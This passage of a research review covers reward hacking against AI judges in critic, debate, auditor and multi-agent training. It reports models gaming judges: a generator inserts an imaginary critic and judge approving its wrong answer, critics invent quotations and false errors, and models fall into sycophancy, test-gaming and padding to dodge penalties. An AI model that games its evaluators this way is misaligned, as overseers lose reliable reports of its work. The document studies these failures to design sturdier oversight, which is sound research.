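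For biographies, the validator first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, because a critic could otherwise invent a false claim and earn reward for refuting it. It then looks up the claim in Wikipedia. For programs, the critic proposes a test input, and the validator runs the generator's program and a reference program on it and compares the results. This outside check still relies partly on a model, because a Qwen model wrote the reference programs. Wu and colleagues kept the ones that passed the dataset's existing tests.

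RLAC raised the share of correct claims in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9% with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 438,949 checks, compared with RLAC's 76,800. The share dipped slightly at the start, when the critic was still poor at finding errors. In one example, the untrained critic disputed the true statement that Amina Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed a claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, noting that the prayer took place in a church hall. On programming, RLAC raised an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model's average over nine scores from 55.1 to 56.6, while training against the dataset's own tests raised it to 55.9.

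#### Freezing the critic

Wu and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with a frozen critic and a four-billion-parameter generator. In a separate test, they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained with the generator | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
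| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The frozen critic led to a marginally higher share of correct claims, partly because the generator said less. Wu and colleagues regard this as inflated precision. Someone who minds errors more than omissions might disagree, because these biographies also contained fewer wrong claims. The critic's failed accusations are a clearer sign of gaming. With the frozen critic, the share of disputed claims that were actually correct soon reached about 81%, while with the trained critic it rose slowly to about 60%. Both generators ended with a similar share of errors, so the frozen critic was apparently missing more of them.

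The programming experiment gave a similar result. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. Its tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and the generator could avoid them by simplifying or shortening its programs without fixing the bugs. The drop probably wasn't due to there being fewer bugs left to find, because the trained critic's share stayed above 39% against a generator that was at least as good.

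The effect on the finished generator is harder to establish. It solved 93.3% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems after training with the adaptive critic and 92.1% after training with the frozen one, a difference of two problems. When GPT-4o instead of Qwen wrote the reference programs, the generator trained with the adaptive critic also scored 92.1%. The bug-finding rates are therefore better evidence for training the critic than the benchmark scores.

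### A model trained to exploit the judge

RLAC's critic looks for faults in the generator's work. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for faults in the judge, which in their case is a frozen reward model. A "Hacker" model earns reward for high scores from the judge and for escaping detection. An "Auditor" reads the judge's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The Auditor is then frozen too, and a new generator trains on

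reward = judge's score × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ,

where γ sets how harshly suspicion cuts the reward. In tests on high-scoring answers, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%.

Ordinary training against the judge raised the sycophancy rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 34.1% to 67.6%, measured by whether the model kept correct answers when a user disagreed. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%. In a programming task where the model could see the tests, the share of programs that gamed them rose from 3.8% to 56.9% without the Auditor and to 18.4% with it. Retraining the judge once on the Hacker's answers helped less, leaving sycophancy at 43.1% and gaming at 32.3%. Beigi and colleagues argue that a generator can eventually get around a judge retrained only once, whereas the Auditor acts throughout the generator's training.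 But the Auditor does not learn during that training either, so the generator might also get around it in a long enough run.

Exploitation also spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only on gaming code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although its reward had nothing to do with sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A team that tolerates some gaming on one kind of task may therefore see damage on others. The Auditor's skill spread less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at spotting padded answers, and one trained on padded answers was fairly good at spotting sycophancy, but neither was much better than chance at spotting gamed code.

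This method would be hard to apply to a verifier that trains alongside the generator, because the activations the Auditor reads would keep changing. Beigi and colleagues list jointly updated reward models among the cases where the method may not work.

### Taking the outside check away

Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to identify the sneaky prover's wrong solutions and reward it for them. If the roles served as labels instead, with every helpful solution counted as right and every sneaky one as wrong, the verifier would learn to approve the helpful prover's mistakes. It could also go back to recognizing each role by its style. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using agreement among answers as a signal, but this can reward a shared error, as it did in *Co-rewarding*. They also hope that what a verifier learns on labelled problems will carry over to unlabelled ones, but they did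 not test this.

Without an answer key, Kim and Lee's faithful translator could still copy the solver's answer, but the verifier could not learn which of those answers were wrong, and about 43% of them were. Training would then favor clear write-ups whether or not the answers were right.

Adversarial Reward Auditing depends less on labels for each task. It treats an answer as a likely exploit if it scores higher than the human-preferred answer and differs from it in the judge's activations. Using confirmed exploits instead did not improve detection. But the preferred answers come from human comparisons, and Beigi and colleagues also checked them against the truth for each task. If a team used its own verdicts to choose the preferred answers, the Auditor would learn to treat errors that those verdicts favored as genuine.

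The random verdicts in the table are the closest test of RLAC without a validator, and they eliminated the whole improvement. Accepting the critic's claims unchecked would be no better, since the critic could then win by alleging a fault in everything. A language model could replace the validator, but the critic would then also earn reward for convincing that model of faults that do not exist.

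## Adversarial critics who must persuade a judge

RLAC's critic earned reward only for faults that an outside validator confirmed. Many tasks have no such validator, so a critic can only argue its case to the judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training models on this kind of argument, which they called debate. They hoped a judge who hears from an opponent would be harder to fool than one who hears only from the generator. But the critic is then rewarded for persuasion too, so it also has a reason to game the judge.

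Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on competition mathematics. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both players reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote. The judge cast eight votes on the final answer, and each player's reward was its share of them, so if the generator won six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

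These shares always add up to 1, so the shared weights gain nothing overall from agreement on a wrong answer. They also gain nothing overall from an answer that is easy to judge, whereas V1-PairRL's shared weights do.

The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems when it tried them itself. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

### What the generator learned without a critic

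In the baseline runs, the judge graded the generator's solutions without a critic. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to impersonate the judge and the critic inside its own solutions. It did this about 90% of the time once training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The generator answered 2⁷ = 128 by counting the possible sets of leftover letters from 1 to 7, on the assumption that letter 9 arrives next and the secretary types it first. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or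 it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the leftovers.

The generator then added a long passage in which an imaginary critic and judge approved the solution, including the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name) and "Easy win". The judge's instructions stated that Bob was not present in the transcript, but the judge accepted the answer anyway. Its explanation also got the solution wrong, saying that the secretary typed letter 9 last instead of first.

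The generator also wrote in a very authoritative tone, took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's weights never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The impersonation, like the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments, is manipulation rather than sycophancy.

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of helping the judge without adding a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions, and the one it preferred received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The generator gamed this pairwise judge faster than the ordinary one for the same number of judgments. Even when both solutions are wrong, the more persuasive one earns the full reward. In the second, the generator had to write short numbered steps. Accuracy then peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort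 away from the mathematics.

Gaming also started sooner when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. When the reward was based on known answers, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was small when a judge gave the reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### What the critic changed

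To detect gaming by either player, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, between the judge's verdicts and the known answers:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *FN* and *TN* are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table shows three invented judges, each grading 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

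| Invented judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge–truth gap | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Fooled by the critic | 35 of 70 | 1 of 30 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

A persuasive generator widens the judge–truth gap, while a persuasive critic makes it negative. Either effect lowers the MCC. The MCC fell steadily in the baseline runs but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

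Debate raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near its peak. A run trained on known answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the peak accuracy that training lost by using the judge instead of known answers.

This percentage is rough because it combines three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and only one run with known answers. If that one run had peaked at 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share recovered would be 66%. The calculated probability that debate has the higher peak is 99.9%, but the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, so the true confidence should be lower.

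Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain because a team without known answers could not tell when to stop the baseline run.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The learning rate in debate was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none shows how long a lone generator would take to game the judge at the lower rate.

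There is some evidence that debate had stabilized, though. The win rate can stay steady while both players improve at the same pace, so the researchers matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Later generators won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed generator until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they didn't cycle through strategies that beat one another in turn.

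### How the critic gamed the judge

With a critic present, the generator no longer impersonated the judge, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic also learned to find real errors. In one problem, the task was to minimize the product of two sums that had to total 8. The generator worked out that one sum could not be below about 3.62 and calculated the product at that value. The critic correctly objected that no positive numbers produce this sum, and the judge ruled against the generator after checking the objection at length.

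Other objections were quibbles, such as a complaint that the problem did not specify real or complex numbers, and they sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but such concessions became rare as training went on. Its default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, but conceding usually lowered its reward. A prompt that told it to argue against every solution led to the same behavior.

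The critic in this design may lie as long as the generator learns to write correct solutions, because only the generator's first answer matters after training. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But the actual critic's arguments were worse than they had hoped. It used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must find a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

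It behaved this way even under a strict word limit. In early experiments without one, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer arguments. Its critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. If a critic wins every debate, no solution earns a reward and the generator stops learning.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. Even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to gaming by default unless something restrains the players.

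The critic also has the advantage of moving second. It can tailor its objection to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any objection. A team without known answers to check against would notice from the rewards if a critic won every debate, but a critic that won a few extra debates with false objections would be much harder to spot.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

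The judge in these runs could solve most of the problems itself. To test debate with a judge that could not, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written reply to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the generator gamed this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the generator's accuracy, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, the generator was almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The stronger judge did not benefit from the generator's reply.

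The critic bluffed more against the weaker judge, which was easily swayed. It regularly invented quotations from the solution, or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, rather than examining the mathematics. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

The reply gave the generator a chance to answer such bluffs. In one debate, the generator's solution was correct, and the critic named no error but urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The generator replied that the derivative was standard, and the judge accepted the answer. The generator also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its replies, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the reply. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the content of the replies and how much from giving the generator the last word.

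### Instructions to mislead and rewards for the truth

Rewards also overrode instructions in another experiment, where the prompt told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Early on, the generator sometimes gave itself away by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy started much lower than usual, but it learned to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate error.

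A critic instructed to mislead the weaker judge kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The generator's peak accuracy was still about the same. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop so easily.

Another experiment used known answers to reward the critic for telling the truth. The solutions came from a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the critic was trained. In one version, the critic gave its own verdict and earned reward if it was right. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other version, the critic earned reward when a frozen judge reached the right verdict after reading its argument. The critic improved slowly in this version, even though the first had shown that the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

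The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. The task was also broader than ordinary debate, because the critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Finding a bad step was not enough, because the judge ruled only on the final answer and flawed reasoning can lead to a right one. A critic might therefore have to solve the whole problem to know which verdict to argue for. Where answers are known, rewarding the generator with the critic's own verdict, much as RL Tango does with its verifier, looks more practical than training the critic to persuade another model.

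### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent debate experiment in which accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was both generator and critic on problems from MATH, and one of the judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. Accuracy still ended up higher than with the judge alone, though lower than with known answers.

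This is possible because the generator learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones with an honest critic, but 50% and 0% with a harsh one. The harsh critic makes the judge reject half of all right answers, but in both cases a right answer is 50 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training can favor right answers about equally. The harsh critic ruins training only when its attacks work equally well on every solution.

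Both experiments therefore ended with a critic that exaggerated and a generator that improved. They differ in how well the judge held up, and there are several possible reasons. The critic in the Qwen experiment could write up to 768 tokens per turn, far more than the 50 to 150 words DeepMind allowed. It also spoke last in the longer debates, whereas DeepMind had the generator speak last. The small Llama judge may have been a poor one, which would fit Wang's finding that a judge's quality affects how easily a generator games it.

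Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why the researchers restricted its reasoning. Easy problems also give a critic fewer real errors to find. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic can win only 5% of debates honestly and has to mislead the judge to win more. If 65% are right, it can win 35% by finding real errors. The two experiments differ in all these respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

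### Whether the critic needs training

A second disagreement is over whether training the critic helps. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. RLAC's frozen critic also missed more errors than its trained one. However, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found that adding a critic helped a great deal but optimizing it added almost nothing.

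Arcadia's experiments did not update any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a Qwen judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading one critique. The researchers then imitated training by selection. An optimized generator submits the highest-scoring of *n* solutions drawn at random, and an optimized critic submits the most damaging of *m* critiques. If there are *N* solutions ranked from worst to best by score, with repeated draws allowed, the chance of submitting the one with rank *k* is

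(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10.

Choosing better critiques could change which solution wins. Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 after three different critiques, and a right one scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The wrong solution wins on average, 0.7 to 0.6, but the right one wins by 0.5 to 0.3 when each is scored after its most damaging critique.

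The main tests used 28 questions from three benchmarks, covering competitive programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead made almost no further difference on any benchmark. A rebuttal from the generator helped with programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs.

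In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, probably because a single score is noisy. Picking the most damaging of many critiques helped very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

Stronger critiques had large effects on some individual questions, which the averages don't show. They helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the critic sometimes worked out a counterexample. One program calculated how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point on a tree with several equal arms. A weak critique contained no counterexample, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tested a tree with two arms of length one and said that the program's answer of 6 should have been 4, which reduced the judge's estimate to zero.

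The most damaging critique won with a false calculation that happened to support the right verdict, which was that the program was wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and reaching the other end takes four more steps on average.

#### What could explain the difference

Selection only chooses among solutions that the untrained model already writes, so it cannot develop a new trick on one question and reuse it on the next. DeepMind's generator apparently did this when impersonation spread to nearly all its solutions. A frozen critic might handle ordinary solutions and still fail against a generator that has trained against it for thousands of debates.

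The untrained critics may also have behaved differently. Arcadia's prompt forbade the critic to concede, while DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training. Training may therefore have improved DeepMind's critic partly by teaching it not to concede, which Arcadia's prompt already required. Kenton and colleagues do not say which prompt their frozen critics received.

Arcadia's models had no private reasoning before they wrote, so a critic often listed several false alarms before a real flaw, which made the judge less likely to accept the real one. Training a critic that can reason before it writes may help more than selecting among such critiques.

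Both results are tentative. DeepMind's runs with frozen critics were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them. Arcadia Alignment calls its results on optimizing the critic inconclusive, because the estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter. A clearer test would freeze DeepMind's critic about a quarter of the way through training, when it had apparently stopped improving, and continue training the generator. If accuracy held up, the critic would need some training but would not have to keep training alongside the generator.

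### When a critic helps a weak judge

Some judges don't benefit from a critic, even before training gives any model a reason to game the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate, in which a critic was free to agree or disagree with the generator's answer, with "consultancy", in which the generator argued for its answer without a critic. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and no model was trained on the verdicts.

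The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the arguments itself, among the correct verdicts that reviewers examined.

| Generator and critic → judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
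| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt but remained statistically significant. The last two differences were not significant.

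Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better at classifying answers than a judge that sees only the problem and the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Both conditions held for the three pairings that benefited and failed for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Their judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The results can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself, because there were only five pairings and the two conditions always held or failed together.

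In every pairing, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that difference cannot predict when a critic helps. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), another account of the same research, describes a capability threshold that the judge must reach for a critic to help. If so, the threshold cannot be a single solve rate for all tasks, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still benefited from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not.

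When the critic helped, the judge's false-positive rate, which matters most for gaming, fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false-negative rate hardly changed. Extra computation did not explain the benefit on the programming problems, since a second independent consultant did not help the judge as much.

Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges reached the same one in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the opening statements. A rebuttal did help the weakened judge in DeepMind's experiment, but the critic there had been trained to win and often bluffed. Untrained critics that are free to agree make fewer false accusations, so the generator has fewer to answer.

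The same difference limits how far the two conditions apply to training. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, whether the critic agreed was itself evidence about the answer, and judges that benefited came within three points of the critic's score. A critic that earns reward only when the generator loses will stop agreeing, as DeepMind's did. The judge then learns nothing from the fact that the critic disagrees, however well the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones, and has to rely on the content of the objection.

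Checking that content does not always require a better judge. A program could compare a critic's quotations with the generator's solution and reject any that do not appear there, much as RLAC's validator confirmed that a disputed claim was in the text. That would stop invented quotations without a word limit or an answer key, but the judge would still have to check the critic's claims about the mathematics.

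## Several subagents sharing one supervisor's reward

In debate, the generator loses whatever the critic gains. In many other teams, the members work together on one answer, and a supervising judge gives the whole team a single score. A credit-assignment rule must then turn that score into a reward for each member, and the choice of rule may affect how much a member gains by misleading the judge.

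### Three ways to divide a reward

Suppose one subagent writes a program and a second adds a message saying that the program passes every test. The judge cannot run the tests and gives the team 0.8. The simplest rule pays both subagents 0.8. Another rule has the judge grade each contribution separately. A third, called counterfactual credit, pays each subagent for the change it caused:

credit for subagent *i* = team's score − score after replacing only *i*'s contribution

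The replacement is another attempt by the same subagent, with the rest of the conversation unchanged. In this invented example, replacing the program lowers the team's score to 0.6, and replacing the message lowers it to 0.5.

| Rule | Reward for the program's writer | Reward for the message's writer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the team's score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The judge grades each member | 0.7 | 0.9 |
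| Counterfactual credit | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

When every subagent receives the team's full score, one that does nothing still gets 0.8 if its teammates earn the team 0.8. Zhang lists this free-riding among the known kinds of reward hacking in teams, and adds that a shared reward becomes a weaker signal about each subagent's own decisions as the team's work gets longer. Grading subagents individually avoids free-riding, but each can then try to inflate its own grade.

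Counterfactual credit gives a subagent nothing for a contribution that doesn't change the judge's score. If two subagents both say that the tests passed, and one such message is enough to convince the judge, replacing either message leaves the score the same, so neither subagent earns credit. This discourages duplicate claims more than false ones, because once one subagent stops making the claim, the other starts earning credit for it. The judge also has to score an extra version of the work for every member. MALT also credits members for what follows from their work, by averaging over branching attempts, but it starts from known answers. In the example above, credit depends only on the judge's opinion, and if the program is broken, the subagent that lied about the tests earns the most.

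### Three coders and a weaker judge

Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 course project at Stanford, compares the three rules. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own small set of trainable weights, discussed a programming problem for up to eight turns and submitted a program. They were told that the conversation was private, but a frozen Llama 3.2 3B judge read all of it, along with the program, and the judge's score was their only reward. The judge never saw the unit tests, which Park ran separately to measure whether the programs were correct.

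After 240 training steps on 200 problems, Park tested the teams on 50 new ones from HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard errors.

| Team and rule | Programs that passed | Judge's score | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subagent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three, shared score | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
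| Three, individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Three, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Across all the runs, the judge gave about four in five failing programs a score of at least 0.5. One problem was to count how many times a short string occurs in a longer one, including overlaps, so "aa" occurs three times in "aaaa". A team submitted Python's built-in count, which ignores overlaps and would return two, and the judge gave it 0.8. The judge praised the team behind another program that failed every test, saying they had "iteratively improved their code through discussion and peer review".

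The difference between counterfactual credit and individual grades is the firmest result, at 0.22, or about four times its standard error. The difference between counterfactual credit and the shared score is the same size but only about 2.6 times its standard error. The single subagent's gap is too uncertain to rank against any of the teams, so the experiment doesn't show that working in a team made gaming worse. These standard errors reflect the spread between training runs, not the choice of problems, and each of the 50 problems counts for two percentage points. The experiment also used only one pair of models and one kind of task.

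Park writes that the effect grows with training, citing a drop in the gap under counterfactual credit from 0.10 at step 120 to 0.03 at step 240. But the gap under individual grades shrank almost as much, from 0.31 to 0.25, so the difference between the two rules barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.22.

A gap of 0.03 also doesn't mean that the judge had become accurate. Over all the runs, failing programs scored 0.61 on average and passing ones 0.73. With 0.61 and 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 as the two error rates in Zhou's formula, a team that passes 60% of the time would have

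gap = 0.4 × 0.61 − 0.6 × 0.27 ≈ 0.08,

and one that passes half the time would have a gap of 0.17. The teams' different accuracy could therefore explain part of the difference between their gaps.

### Why credit from a flawed judge might help

It is not obvious why counterfactual credit should reduce gaming. Park argues that it ties each member's reward to that member's real effect, but the effect it measures is on the judge's score. COMA, the 2018 method that Park adapted, was designed to make learning less noisy in teams whose shared reward came from the task itself.

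The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning suggests that it should make little difference to what the team learns in the end. Let π(*a*) be the probability that a subagent makes contribution *a*, and let *b* be an amount subtracted from its reward that does not depend on *a*. The subtraction changes the average update by

−*b* × Σ π(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) = −*b* × ∇Σ π(*a*) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the score of a replacement therefore removes noise but leaves the average incentive alone. If fooling the judge raises the team's score, a less noisy reward should help the team learn to do it faster.

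The argument can fail in a conversation, because teammates reply to what a subagent writes. Suppose a reviewer persuades the programmer to announce that the tests passed. If counterfactual credit is calculated by replacing only the reviewer's message, the programmer's announcement stays in place, so the judge's score hardly changes and the reviewer gets almost no credit. Counterfactual credit could therefore weaken the reward for misleading the judge through a teammate, but it would equally weaken the reward for giving a teammate good advice.

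A more mundane explanation is that counterfactual credit trained the team less hard against the judge. Park describes an update that multiplies the team's GRPO advantage by each subagent's credit, so a shared score of about 0.7 gives a much larger update than a counterfactual credit of 0.05. Counterfactual credit can also be negative. If a team scored below average (an advantage of −1) and one subagent had lowered the score by 0.2, the product is +0.2, so training would encourage that subagent's harmful contribution. The code may handle this case differently from Park's description.

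The results fit this explanation fairly well. The judge's score ended 0.12 lower under counterfactual credit than under the shared score, whereas a rule that only removed noise should have raised it. That lower score accounts for more than half of the difference in the gap. When Park replaced one trained subagent with its untrained original, no team's score changed by more than 0.03, which also suggests that individual contributions had little effect on the judge's score. But the team did learn something under counterfactual credit, since the share of its training programs that passed rose by 0.13, nearly as much as the 0.15 under the shared score.

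Comparing the rules after each team has moved equally far from its starting model, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models, would help separate the two explanations. If counterfactual credit still gave a smaller gap, the cause would be how it divides the reward.

Park also found that a simple classifier could identify episodes with a large gap from the words of the conversation alone, with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Park takes this as a sign that the content of the conversation misled the judge. But hard problems produce more failing programs and so larger gaps, and the classifier may have relied partly on the vocabulary of those problems.

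### Rewards for persuading teammates

Park's teams were rewarded for discussion only if it affected the judge. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), led by a different Park, also rewards the discussion itself. Several small models answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and answer again, usually for two or three turns. The majority answer becomes the final one. Unlike the critics in adversarial debate, these models all gain when the others are right.

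The judge is a verifier that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. It learned to do this from solutions labelled right or wrong, and its verdicts were about 91% accurate on grade-school mathematics. The debaters then trained on its scores, using different questions. MAPoRL describes its method as co-training, but only the debaters train together, while the verifier stays frozen.

One version of the reward also counts the answers that come after a debater's own, so a debater can be rewarded for a poor answer that leads the team to a good one. With no discount for later turns, the reward is the average of the debater's own score and the team's average score in each later turn. If a debater's first answer scores 0.2 and the two debaters' next answers score 0.8 and 0.6, its reward is (0.2 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.45.

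Park and colleagues added bonuses for changing one's own mind and for changing other people's:

| What happens between two turns | Effect on the debater's reward |
|---|---|
| Its own answer goes from wrong to right | Bonus |
| Its own answer goes from right to wrong | Penalty |
| The majority goes from wrong to right | Bonus |
| The majority goes from right to wrong | Penalty |

The size of each bonus depends on which debaters were right beforehand. For example, a debater that abandons a wrong answer can earn a different bonus depending on whether it followed a correct majority or departed from a wrong one.

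A debater therefore gains reward from persuasion only when its answer is correct, and it loses reward if it talks the majority into a wrong one. This protection depends on knowing which answers are right. If a team used the verifier's estimate instead, debaters could earn the bonus by spreading an answer that the verifier overrated.

The bonuses are tied less closely to what each debater caused. A debater gets one whenever the majority improves, even if another debater caused the improvement. Counterfactual credit is meant to solve this problem. A debater can also earn a bonus when its own answer was wrong, on the theory that a wrong answer may contain useful steps. In principle, this could reward deliberate mistakes, though they would lower the debater's score from the verifier.

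Rewarding debaters for following a correct majority cut how often they abandoned a right answer that the majority shared from 5.3% to 2.7%. Park and colleagues also report that a bonus for persuading others with a right answer did not help, while a bonus for useful wrong answers did. However, the differences they print do not match their columns as labelled, so the effect of these bonuses is unclear.

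Training did improve the discussions overall. On GSM8K, the accuracy of untrained models fell from 67.7% to 64.0% over three turns, while that of models trained on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. Some of this gain may come from learning to use the verifier, because the prompt for each later turn shows the debaters the verifier's score for every answer. A debater that learned to copy the highest-scoring answer would also do better if the verifier was usually right.

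#### What the debaters exploited

The debaters also learned to exploit the scoring. They began giving very short answers, so Park and colleagues penalized anything under 50 tokens. Some models then got around the limit by ending the text with a different token. On the sentence task, the debaters padded their answers with meaningless text, so the researchers added a separate check for whether an answer contained any reasoning. The researchers also penalized repeated words and text added after the final answer. They say these measures greatly reduced the problem, but they give no rates.

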